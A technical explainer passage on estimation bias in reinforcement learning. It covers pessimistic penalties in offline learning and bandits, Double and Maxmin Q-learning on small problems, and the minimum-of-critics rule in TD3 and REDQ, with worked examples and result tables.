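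Jin and colleagues gave an explicit penalty for *linear* problems, in which the rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. In the simplest case, with one feature for each state-action pair, the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data, so four times as much data roughly halves the penalty. They also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the one that uses this penalty by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still bases its treatment of offline learning on this principle, and includes a version of Q-learning that subtracts a penalty in each update.

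### A margin has to cover the error

The theorem does not supply a valid penalty for a neural network. For linear problems, it assumes that the model has the correct form, so only noise and missing data can cause errors. If the model has the wrong form, like the straight line fitted to the peaked dose-response curve, a penalty based on the disagreement between fits can be zero while the error is large. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure of earlier penalty methods in practice to poor uncertainty estimates.

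One practical substitute is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that this is also a subtraction:

$$\min(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{Q_1 + Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1 - Q_2|}{2}.$$

If two critics estimate 50 and 54, taking the lower estimate subtracts a penalty of 2, half the gap, from the average of 52. This penalty is at least as large as the average's error only if the correct value lies between the two estimates. Suppose each critic is equally likely to be too high or too low. If their errors are independent, both are too high 25% of the time, and the lower estimate is then still an overestimate. If their errors always have the same sign, this happens 50% of the time. The lower of two critics is therefore a pessimistic estimate, but not a lower bound that holds with high probability.

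Other methods penalize the learner for departing from the policy that collected the data, instead of estimating uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues proved that this penalty amounts to assigning the largest possible uncertainty to every departure. They place several deep-learning methods in this family, including Conservative Q-Learning. The penalty is safe, but it does not shrink as the dataset grows, so these methods may fail to find the optimal policy even with infinite data.

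Coverage also cannot make up for every weakness in the model. Che reports a proof that data covering one good policy is not enough if the model is only guaranteed to represent that policy's values. Some problems of this kind require an impractically large dataset, whatever the algorithm. Policy-improvement methods evaluate many policies along the way, and errors in the model's values for those policies can lead the learner to a poor one.

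### One familiar option and a hundred unfamiliar ones

A *bandit* is a problem with a single choice and no later states. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time, so it is worth 0.6, and the dataset contains 1,000 trials of it. Another 100 options are worth 0.3 each, and the dataset contains one trial of each, with an outcome of 0 or 1.

About 30 of the 100 single trials will succeed, which gives those options an average of 1. A greedy learner picks the option with the highest average, so it chooses one of these and gets 0.3 on average. It would avoid this mistake if all 100 trials failed, but the probability of that is $0.7^{100}$, or about 3 in $10^{16}$.

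A lower confidence bound subtracts a margin that depends on the number of trials. For $K$ options with outcomes between 0 and 1, a standard margin after $n$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With this margin, the chance that any option's lower bound exceeds its true value is at most $\delta$. For $K = 101$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.06 after 1,000 trials and 1.95 after one. The familiar option scores about 0.54 and the lucky ones $-0.95$, so the pessimistic learner chooses the familiar option and gets 0.6. It would have made the same choice with a quarter of the margin.

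Now let each of the 100 unfamiliar options be worth 0.9. About 90 of their trials succeed, and the greedy learner picks one of the successful options and gets 0.9. But the lower bounds of those options are only $-0.95$, so the pessimistic learner again chooses the familiar option and gets 0.3 less than the greedy learner. More trials of the familiar option would not help. An unfamiliar option would need about 30 trials with an average of 0.9 before its lower bound exceeded the familiar option's, which is 0.54.

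The lower bounds don't use the combined results of the unfamiliar options. If 90 of the 100 single trials succeed, these options are probably good, and if only 30 succeed, they are probably poor. Shrinking each option's estimate strongly towards the group's average would lead to the right choice in both versions. This works because the 100 options are alike. If one were worth 0.9 and the others 0.3, the average would be little help in deciding which one to pick.

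### The worst case does not favour pessimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied a family of rules that pick the option with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{a}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average outcome of option $i$ over $n_i$ trials. A negative $a$ gives a lower confidence bound, $a = 0$ is the greedy rule, and a positive $a$ gives an *upper confidence bound*, which is an optimistic score. They compared the rules by their worst-case regret over all problems with the same numbers of trials. A rule is *minimax optimal* if no other rule has a much smaller worst-case regret.

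They proved that no rule of any kind can reduce the worst-case regret below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of trials of the least-tried option. Every rule in the family comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, as long as $a$ stays within the usual confidence margin. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal up to that factor.

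The two versions of the bandit illustrate why. The greedy and optimistic rules lose 0.3 when the unfamiliar options are poor, and the pessimistic rule loses 0.3 when they are good. The worst case for any rule involves options with little data, and making the rule more or less pessimistic only changes which problem is worst.

No rule is best under a finer comparison either. Xiao and colleagues proved that every rule has some problem on which its regret is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another minimax-optimal rule. The results that do favour pessimism are narrower.

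One concerns the conditions under which each rule does well. For the pessimistic rule, the proof is short. Let $b_i$ be the margin for option $i$, let $k$ be the chosen option and let $m$ be the best one. If all the margins are valid, then

$$\mu_m - \mu_k \;\le\; \mu_m - (\hat\mu_k - b_k) \;\le\; \mu_m - (\hat\mu_m - b_m) \;\le\; 2b_m.$$

The pessimistic rule's regret is at most twice the margin of the best option, so its bound is small if one good option has been tried many times. The optimistic rule's bound is small only if every option worse than some good option has been tried many times. The greedy rule's bound also requires many trials of that good option.

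Data seldom cover all the bad options well and all the good ones poorly. Xiao and colleagues formalized this by choosing at random which of $k$ options are well tested. With ten options, five of them well tested, the pessimistic rule has a smaller regret bound than the optimistic rule with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two options, one of them well tested, the guaranteed probability is only 50%. The theorem compares bounds rather than actual regrets, but in simulations with many options, the pessimistic rule was also the best of the three on nearly all problems. The theorem's result depends on the random choice and would reverse if data collectors systematically avoided good options.

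Pessimism is also nearly optimal if the criterion allows more regret on problems where the best option's value is harder to estimate. The greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad by that measure. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the criterion favours what pessimism does well. Xiao and colleagues call the result a characterization of pessimism, and conclude that pessimism helps when the data contain enough information about the value of the best option.

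These findings do not contradict Jin and colleagues, whose bound depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy. They differ over which problems should count towards the worst case. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) describes a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that lower confidence bounds are again optimal for a wide range of bandits if the worst case includes only problems with at least a given degree of coverage.

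### Optimism when the learner can gather data

The case for pessimism is weaker when the learner can test its estimates by collecting new data. An optimistic learner that overrates an option will try it and correct the estimate from the outcomes, whereas a pessimistic learner that underrates an option may never try it and so never correct the mistake. For this reason, learners that collect their own data commonly add a bonus for uncertainty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the same bonus is harmful offline, where the learner cannot correct the inflated estimate before acting on it.

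The bandit shows how much the time horizon matters. Suppose the learner starts with the same 1,100 trials, chooses repeatedly and adds each outcome to its data. With the margins used above, the approximate total losses compared with always choosing the best option are:

| Unfamiliar options worth | Rule | After 10 choices | After 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Pessimistic | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Optimistic | 3 | 1,000 |
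| 0.9 | Pessimistic | 3 | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | Optimistic | 0 | 0 |

When the unfamiliar options are poor, the optimistic learner needs about 35 more trials of each to discover this, and then it loses almost nothing. When the unfamiliar options are good, the pessimistic learner keeps losing 0.3 per choice. After 10 choices, the two learners have equal worst-case losses, which agrees with Xiao and colleagues' result. After 10,000 choices, the optimistic learner's worst-case loss is smaller.

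Sentenac and colleagues still find a reason for pessimism in short deployments by comparing each rule with the policy that collected the data. In the bandit, that policy picked the familiar option 1,000 times out of 1,100, so its average reward is 0.57 if the other options are worth 0.3 and 0.63 if they are worth 0.9. The pessimistic rule gets 0.6, so it is never more than 0.03 below that average. The optimistic rule starts 0.27 below it if the other options are worth 0.3. A hospital or company replacing a working policy may care more about that drop than about missing an improvement.

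Sentenac and colleagues designed an algorithm that begins pessimistically and becomes more optimistic as it collects data. They proved that, for bandits, it performs nearly as well at any point as the better of the pessimistic and optimistic rules, and that it does not need to be told in advance how long it will run.

An actor-critic learner that controls a simulated robot gathers new data, so the argument for optimism applies to the actions it tries. Between trials, however, it trains repeatedly on stored experience. Buckman and colleagues describe this store as a temporarily fixed dataset and suggest that pessimism could allow more training per trial. A learner can be optimistic about what to test next and pessimistic in the values it trains on, but their theorems do not cover this combination because the policy keeps changing the data.

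### When a limit on change replaces the margin

Recent theorems show that a learner may not need an uncertainty margin if its objective already keeps it close to a reference policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, studied the objective that developers commonly use when they train language models on human preferences. It is the expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_0$. The best policy for this objective is

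$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{\eta\, r(a)}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no option's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{\eta}$. An overestimated option can therefore become more likely, but its probability cannot rise to 1.

In the bandit with poor unfamiliar options, if the reference policy is the one that collected the data, it picks the 30 or so lucky options 2.7% of the time in total. With $\eta = 1$, a learner that puts the raw averages into the formula raises this share to only 4.1%. With $\eta = 10$, the limit on change is so loose that the share rises to 62%. Using the lower confidence bounds instead of the raw averages would reduce it to almost zero.

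Wu and colleagues proved that a learner using raw estimates can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of this objective with a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Without the KL term, the worst case requires a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. They also proved that when a learner collects new data, its total regret grows only logarithmically with time, even without a bonus for uncertainty. In their simulations of that setting, with six actions and $\eta = 1$, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods.

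The drawback is a constant that grows exponentially with $\eta$. Under the usual model of preferences, the number of comparisons in the offline guarantee includes a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, which is about 7 for $\eta = 1$ and nearly 500 million for $\eta = 10$.

In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) proved that pessimism avoids this factor. They analysed a learner that inserts lower confidence bounds into the same formula. Its loss depends on a coverage number $C$, the largest factor by which the best policy raises any option's probability above its probability under the reference policy. For a given number of situations and options, the loss after $n$ samples is at most proportional to $\eta C/n$ when the KL term is strong and to $\sqrt{C/n}$ when it is weak, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved matching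 lower bounds on the loss of any algorithm, so pessimism is nearly optimal at all strengths of the KL term.

The number $C$ cannot exceed $e^{\eta}$ and is often far smaller. In the bandit with poor unfamiliar options and $\eta = 10$, $C$ is about 1.1, while $e^{\eta}$ is about 22,000. The comparison with greedy sampling is not exact, because Ji and colleagues assume the learner observes rewards directly, while Wu and colleagues use preferences. The exponential factor also comes from an upper bound, so greedy sampling may do better than its guarantee.

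Together, these results imply that an uncertainty margin is optional when the policy must stay close to its reference, and valuable when it may move far away. Some caution is still needed in both cases, since Buckman and colleagues would count the KL term itself as a crude form of pessimism. Wu and colleagues assume that the true preferences are among the models the learner considers, so their guarantee does not cover a reward model with a systematic error. The KL term only limits how far the policy can exploit such an error.

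## Small problems whose true values are known

The theorems give the direction of the bias and its worst-case size. To see how large the bias actually gets and whether it does harm, researchers use problems small enough that they can calculate the true values and compare them with the learned ones. The learner stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each state-action pair, which avoids the approximation errors that a neural network could add.

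### One table to choose, another to value

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, gave Q-learning separate data for choosing an action and for valuing it, a remedy already familiar from one-off decisions. The learner keeps two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and picks one at random to update after each step. An update of $Q^A$ takes the form

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} Q^A(s',a), \qquad Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\,Q^B(s',a^{*}) - Q^A(s,a)\big],$$

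where the learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap to the target that one update closes. $Q^A$ determines which next action looks best, but $Q^B$ supplies its value. When the learner updates $Q^B$, the tables swap roles. Each table learns from different experiences, so a lucky reward that puts an action at the top of $Q^A$ does not also raise its value in $Q^B$.

This removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. Even if $Q^B$ values the chosen action correctly on average, that action is sometimes worse than the best one, which pulls the average below the best action's value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and noise gives the wrong one the highest value in $Q^A$ 20% of the time. The value from $Q^B$ then averages 0.8 instead of 1. If all the actions are equally good, no choice is wrong and the bias disappears. For the three worthless options, this method gives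 an average of 0, while taking the single highest estimate gives 0.85.

### Roulette and a small grid

Van Hasselt's first test was roulette. The learner can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, which pays nothing. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the right decision is to walk away. The learner updated its value estimate for every action in each of 100,000 rounds, with a discount factor of 0.95. At the end, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between \$22.63 and \$22.67. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster and did not underestimate them significantly.

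The bets have almost the same inflated value because they all lead back to the same state. Walking away ends the game, so its value stays at 0 and every bet looks better.

The inflation lasts so long partly because of the learning rate, which was $1/n$ for the $n$-th update of an entry. With this rate, when a state's value feeds back into itself, an early error shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, about 56% of the error remains after 100,000 updates. A rate of $1/n^{0.8}$, which gives more weight to recent updates, brought the estimates down to about \$9.60.

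In the second test, the learner starts in one corner of a small grid, four moves from the goal. Each step before the goal gives a reward of $-12$ or $+10$ with equal probability, which averages $-1$. Any action at the goal gives $+5$ and ends the episode, so the best route averages 0.2 per step. Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning over 10,000 steps, but its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly any closer to the true value of 0.36. The accuracy of a learner's values is therefore a poor measure of the quality of its decisions.

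Lee and Lee (2023), in *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors*, repeated the grid experiment with 10,000 runs. Q-learning's average reward stayed near $-1$ per step, which is what a learner gets for wandering without reaching the goal. They then moved the noise to the goal. Each step before it now gave a reward of exactly $-1$, and the goal gave $-35$ or $+45$, which still averages 5. The best route was the same, but overestimation now made the goal more attractive, and Double Q-learning was the slowest method to approach an average reward of 0.2 per step. Two methods that take a minimum over several tables did better than both Q-learning and Double Q-learning.

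### The sign of one average reward

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, reduced this reversal to a problem with two states. In state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also pays 0 but leads to state B, which offers eight actions. Each of them ends the episode with a reward of $\mu$ plus noise drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1. In one version $\mu$ is $+0.1$, so the learner should go left, and in the other it is $-0.1$, so the learner should go right. (The article's main text gives the means as $\pm 1$, but its plots and appendix use $\pm 0.1$.)

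Their algorithm, Maxmin Q-learning, keeps $N$ tables and uses the lowest of their estimates for each action:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i \le N} Q^i(s',a').$$

With $N = 1$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and each additional table lowers the target. Under Thrun and Schwartz's assumptions, with errors of up to $\varepsilon$, Lan and colleagues calculated that the bias of one backup for $M$ actions is

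$$\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 - 2t), \qquad t = \prod_{k=1}^{M} \frac{k}{k + 1/N}.$$

With the eight actions of state B, the formula gives:

| Number of tables | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, in units of $\gamma\varepsilon$ | +0.78 | +0.40 | −0.06 | −0.30 | −0.44 |

These figures assume that $\varepsilon$ stays the same. If the tables have to share a fixed amount of data, each one has larger errors.

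The experiment compared Q-learning, Double Q-learning and Maxmin Q-learning with 2, 4, 6 and 8 tables, averaging 5,000 runs for each. The learners chose at random 10% of the time, so the ideal share of left moves was 95% with the positive mean and 5% with the negative mean. With the positive mean, Q-learning approached the ideal fastest. Maxmin Q-learning also moved towards it with every number of tables, but Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. With the negative mean, every method reached the ideal. Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by Maxmin Q-learning with the larger numbers of tables. According to the formula, four tables nearly cancel the bias, but four was not the best number in either version.

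### Why overestimates tend to correct themselves

Lan and colleagues attribute the reversal to exploration. A learner that overrates state B visits it often, which is useful when B is good and wasteful when B is poor. Underrating B has the opposite effect.

Suppose a greedy learner correctly estimates one option's value at 1.5 but estimates another's at 2 when it is really worth 1. It picks the second option, receives about 1 each time, and switches to the first once its estimate for the second falls below 1.5. If the second option is instead worth 2 but estimated at 1, the learner never picks it, so the estimate stays at 1.

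*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) reports simulations of this asymmetry with two options, worth 1 and 0.75, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 rounds of greedy choices, both options' averages were too low in 39% of runs, and neither average was too low in 11%. Both figures would be 25% if the number of trials of each option had been fixed in advance. Choosing at random 10% of the time removed much of the asymmetry, changing the figures to 29% and 20%.

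A learning method can exploit overestimation early in training. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) starts with the maximum in its target and gradually replaces it with the value of the action that the policy takes. In a toy problem, more noise led to more overestimation early on, which encouraged exploration, but the final values still matched those from a method without the maximum.

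Trying an action does not correct every overestimate. In roulette, the estimated values were still far too high after the program had updated every bet 100,000 times. New outcomes correct the estimate of a bet's immediate payoff, but each target also includes the highest estimate at the next state, which reintroduces the overestimate. Van Hasselt therefore distinguishes this bias from deliberate optimism about options that the learner has rarely tried.

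The learner's control over its own data can also make Double Q-learning underestimate when theory predicts no bias. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested a bandit in which every option has an average reward of 0, with a standard deviation of 10. The learner faces the same choice again and again with a discount factor of 0.95, so the true value is 0. The learned values, averaged over 1,000 runs, were:

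| Method | 20 options | 80 options |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +24.6 | +39.6 |
| Maxmin Q-learning, two tables | +4.5 | +12.2 |
| Double Q-learning | −27.4 | −53.5 |

All the options are equally good, so Double Q-learning would be unbiased if its two tables were independent. The large negative values probably arise because the learner chooses which actions to try by the average of both tables. An action with high values in both tables gets more trials, which correct its estimates. An action that is too high in $Q^A$ and too low in $Q^B$ has a mediocre average, so the learner rarely tries it. It then stays at the top of $Q^A$, and its low value in $Q^B$ keeps entering the targets.

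Li and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the $K$ highest-valued actions in one table and uses the highest value the other table gives to any of them. Double Q-learning is the case $K = 1$. With 80 options, the learned value rises from $-34.9$ for $K = 2$ to $-0.6$ for $K = 6$ and $+7.9$ for $K = 8$. But the best $K$ depends on the problem (about 3 with 20 options), and they found it by comparing the results with the known true value.

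### Opposite errors in the same problem

A single setting for the whole problem may not be enough. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, constructed a bandit with a group of noisy actions on each side, in which Q-learning can fail on one side and Double Q-learning on the other. They also proved that if a side has $k$ equally good actions with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $N$ trials of each action Q-learning overestimates that side by an average of at least

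$$0.68\,\gamma\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{N}}.$$

Suppose the left side offers ten actions that always pay 0.1, and the right side offers ten that pay $-0.1$ on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If we ignore discounting, the learner overestimates the right side by at least 0.51 on average after 100 trials of each action, so the right side appears to be worth about 0.4, more than the left. The average overestimate cannot fall below the true difference of 0.2 until the learner has tried each action about 660 times.

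Döring and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the correction to the noise in each action's returns. It gives the Double Q-learning target a weight of 75% for actions whose returns vary much more than the average for actions in the same state, 25% for those whose returns vary much less, and 50% for the rest. This is closer to pessimism as an uncertainty penalty, because less certain estimates get a larger correction. In a grid with a decoy goal and a noisy, low-reward region, the algorithm's estimates were much less biased than those of Q-learning or Double Q-learning.

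### A poor solution that sustains itself

Underestimation can do lasting harm even when the learner tries every action. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the first state, staying gives a reward of 1.1 per step, so staying forever has a value of 110. Leaving gives a reward of 1 and leads to a second state that gives 1 per step forever, so leaving has a value of 100. Every update adds an independent error between $-1$ and 1 to each estimate.

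If the learner already values the first state at 110, staying looks 10 better than leaving, and the errors are too small to hide the difference. But if it values that state at 100.16, staying appears to be worth $1.1 + 0.99 \times 100.16 = 100.26$, only 0.26 more than leaving. The errors then give leaving the highest value in the choosing table 38% of the time. A policy that leaves with that probability at each step has a true value of 100.16, so the low estimate sustains itself. The estimate tends to climb to 110 only once it exceeds 101.16.

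Ren and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs with normally distributed errors, deliberately starting the values at 100. Nearly a third of the runs had not found the best solution after 200,000 iterations, although each iteration updated every action in both states. In a slightly different problem, clipped double Q-learning, a common variant in actor-critic methods, also has several points where its values can settle.

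Switching back to Q-learning would not help here. The higher of two independent errors averages $1/3$, which accumulates to 33 in the second state and raises its value to about 133. Leaving then looks almost as good as staying, and the learner prefers to stay only about 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues instead put a lower bound on the target, using a rough estimate from a separate method. A bound of 100.5 was enough to free the learner, even though the true value is 110.

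These examples show that either direction of bias can lead to bad decisions, but they cannot show which direction is more harmful in a large neural network. In a table, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged, and experimenters can make the errors independent. Ren and colleagues point out that a training step on a network can unpredictably affect states outside the current batch, and that more data or a larger network does not simply remove the resulting errors. With networks, too, the best direction of bias depends on the task. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) reports that it varied between simulated robot control tasks, and that overestimation sometimes accompanied higher returns.

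## Simulated control: taking the lower of two critics

In a physics simulator, researchers can check a critic network's value estimates by running the current actor from many states, adding up the discounted rewards it collects, and comparing the average with what the critic predicted. Most of these tests use MuJoCo, a simulator whose standard tasks include Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), Ant (four legs), HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

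Fujimoto and colleagues applied this check to *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm with a single critic. During a million steps of training on Hopper and Walker2d, they averaged the critic's values over 10,000 states. They estimated the true average from 1,000 episodes that began in states from the stored experience. The critic's values were clearly too high on both tasks. This was the first sign that the bias builds up over a whole training run, since their proof covers only a single small update.

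Another experiment linked the inflation to the actor. Critics usually compute their targets with a *target network*, a copy that slowly follows the current network. Fujimoto and colleagues removed this lag on Hopper. The critic's values fluctuated more but still settled when the policy stayed fixed, and they diverged when the actor kept learning from the critic.

An average bias can hide large errors of opposite sign. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore also measured how much the bias varies between state-action pairs. A critic that is 20 too high for half the actions and 20 too low for the other half has no average bias, but it can mislead the actor in a way that a uniform bias would not.

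### From Double DQN to clipped double Q-learning

An existing remedy was *Double DQN*, a neural-network version of Double Q-learning. It uses the current network to choose the next action and the target network to value it. The equivalent for an actor-critic method uses the current actor and the target critic:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', \pi_\phi(s')).$$

Fujimoto and colleagues found that this overestimated about as much as DDPG. An actor changes only slightly with each update, so the current and target networks stay similar and make similar errors. They also tried two separate actor-critic pairs, in which each critic evaluated the other pair's actions. This reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it, because the critics' errors were not independent. Both critics learned from the same stored experience, and each used the other's estimates in its targets.

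Their solution was *clipped double Q-learning*, which uses the lower of the two estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s', a').$$

Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates can never make the target higher than it would be with the first critic alone. The second critic lowers the target when its estimate is below the first's and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

The full algorithm is *twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient*, or TD3. Each step of training works as follows:

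1. The actor chooses an action, the program adds random noise for exploration, and it stores the state, action, reward and next state.
2. The program draws 100 stored transitions at random. For each one, the target actor proposes an action in the next state, and the program adds a small amount of noise to it. This *smoothing* makes it harder for the actor to exploit a narrow false peak in the critic's values.
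3. Both target critics value the resulting action, and the lower value goes into the target.
4. Both critics learn from this same target.
5. On every second step, the actor moves uphill on the first critic, and the target networks move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones. The delay gives the critics time to reduce their errors before the actor responds to them.

Fujimoto and colleagues accept that the minimum may underestimate values, but they consider this much less harmful than overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error. But the small problems with known values showed that a learner seldom corrects its estimate of an action it avoids.

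Taking the minimum also lowers noisy estimates more than reliable ones. If two critics are right on average and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower estimate averages $0.56\sigma$ below the true value.

### What happens when the critics share their errors

Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and each critic's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The actor picks the action that the first critic rates highest. The first critic's estimate for that action averages $+0.85$, as in the example of the three worthless options. If the second critic's errors are independent, its estimate for the same action averages 0.

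The average of the lower estimate is the average sum of the two estimates minus the average of the higher one. The two estimates sum to 0.85 on average. The higher one is the largest of four independent draws, the first critic's three estimates and the second critic's one, and it averages 1.03. The lower one therefore averages $0.85 - 1.03 = -0.18$.

This result depends on the critics' independence:

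| Correlation of the critics' errors | First critic | Second critic | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.85 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | +0.85 | +0.42 | +0.22 |
| 1 | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.85 |

If both critics make identical errors, taking the minimum removes none of the bias. If their errors have a correlation of about 0.25, it cancels the bias almost exactly, but nobody sets that correlation deliberately. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same bias at every state, bootstrapping would turn a bias of $-0.18$ into about $-18$ and one of $+0.85$ into about $+84$.

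TD3's critics start from different random parameters, but they train on the same data towards the same targets. If the critics were lookup tables, this would eventually make them identical. Each update with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the gap between corresponding entries by $1-\alpha$, so taking the minimum gradually stops having any effect. Fujimoto and colleagues use this to prove that the table version converges to the optimal values, since it ends up as ordinary Q-learning. Neural networks can continue to disagree, especially about actions that are rare in the data, but training towards shared targets does not ensure that they disagree wherever they are wrong.

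### How much the minimum contributes to TD3

Fujimoto and colleagues ran TD3 ten times on each task and then removed or replaced one component at a time. These are the average returns at the end of training:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
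| Without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double Q-learning instead of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing the minimum cuts the return by 80% on Ant, far more than removing either of the other components, and by more than 40% on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah the return rises by 260, which is small compared with the standard deviation between runs of about 860 in the main results. Still, the best version on HalfCheetah used the Double DQN remedy, which had hardly reduced overestimation on the tasks where Fujimoto and colleagues measured it.

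The effect of taking the minimum also depends on the other components. When Fujimoto and colleagues added it to their basic DDPG without delay or smoothing, the return on Ant rose from 564 to 3,819. On Hopper the return rose only from 1,062 to 1,134, and on HalfCheetah it fell from 8,401 to 6,470.

Only part of TD3's advantage over earlier algorithms comes from pessimism. The original DDPG scored 3,163 on HalfCheetah, and changes to the network and training settings alone raised this to 8,401. On Ant, the same changes lowered the score from 816 to 564, so TD3's gain there comes from its new components. Later versions of the widely used algorithm *soft actor-critic* (SAC) also adopted the minimum of two critics.

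### A dial for pessimism

The minimum is one setting of a more general rule. With $N$ critics, let $\bar Q$ be the mean of their estimates and $\sigma_Q$ the standard deviation:

$$Q_\beta = \bar Q - \beta\,\sigma_Q, \qquad \sigma_Q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Q_i - \bar Q)^2}.$$

With two critics, $\sigma_Q = |Q_1 - Q_2|/2$, so $\beta = 1$ subtracts half the gap between the estimates from their average, which gives the minimum. With $\beta = 0$ the target is the average, and a negative $\beta$ makes it optimistic. For estimates of 50 and 54, the target value is 50 with $\beta = 1$, 51 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 54 with $\beta = -1$.

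The value of $\beta$ that gives the minimum depends on how an algorithm defines the deviation. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) does not divide by $N$, which makes its deviation larger by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. It also adds the deviation instead of subtracting it. With both differences, the minimum corresponds to $\beta = -1/\sqrt{2}$.

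### Ten critics, two at a time

More critics can give a steadier estimate, but the minimum over all of them becomes more pessimistic as their number grows, as with the tables in Maxmin Q-learning. Chen and colleagues avoided this with *randomized ensembled double Q-learning*, or REDQ, which trains ten critics but picks two at random for each update and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. All ten critics learn from that target, and the actor learns from the average of their estimates.

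Averaged over all possible pairs, the lowest of the ten estimates has a weight of 20% in the target and the second lowest about 18%, with the weights falling to zero for the highest. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the expected bias of one backup depends only on how many critics enter the minimum. Adding more critics makes their average less variable but does not change that bias.

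REDQ was designed to learn from less data. It updates its critics 20 times for every step in the simulator, compared with once in standard SAC. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that updating this often increases overestimation. SAC with 20 updates per step did poorly on Ant and Humanoid, and its bias fluctuated and varied widely between actions. REDQ's bias stayed slightly negative and nearly uniform.

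REDQ reached a return of 5,000 on Ant after 153,000 simulator steps, compared with 771,000 for standard SAC. On Humanoid, it needed 255,000 steps instead of 945,000. Across four tasks, it was about five times as data-efficient on average. It requires more computation, since each update trains ten critics.

Further tests on Ant separated the effects of the ensemble and the minimum. An agent that averaged ten critics and made 20 updates per step did better than SAC with 20 updates, but worse than REDQ. The averaging agent's mean bias was slightly closer to zero than REDQ's, but its bias varied more between actions. Taking the minimum over too many critics made the value estimates so low that learning suffered. When Chen and colleagues took the minimum over the whole ensemble, as in Maxmin Q-learning, training became unstable with more than three critics.

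### Cutting off the highest predictions

*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) introduced a finer adjustment called *truncated quantile critics*. Each critic predicts a distribution of possible returns, represented by a set of values called *atoms*. The algorithm pools the atoms of all critics, discards the highest few and trains the critics on the rest.

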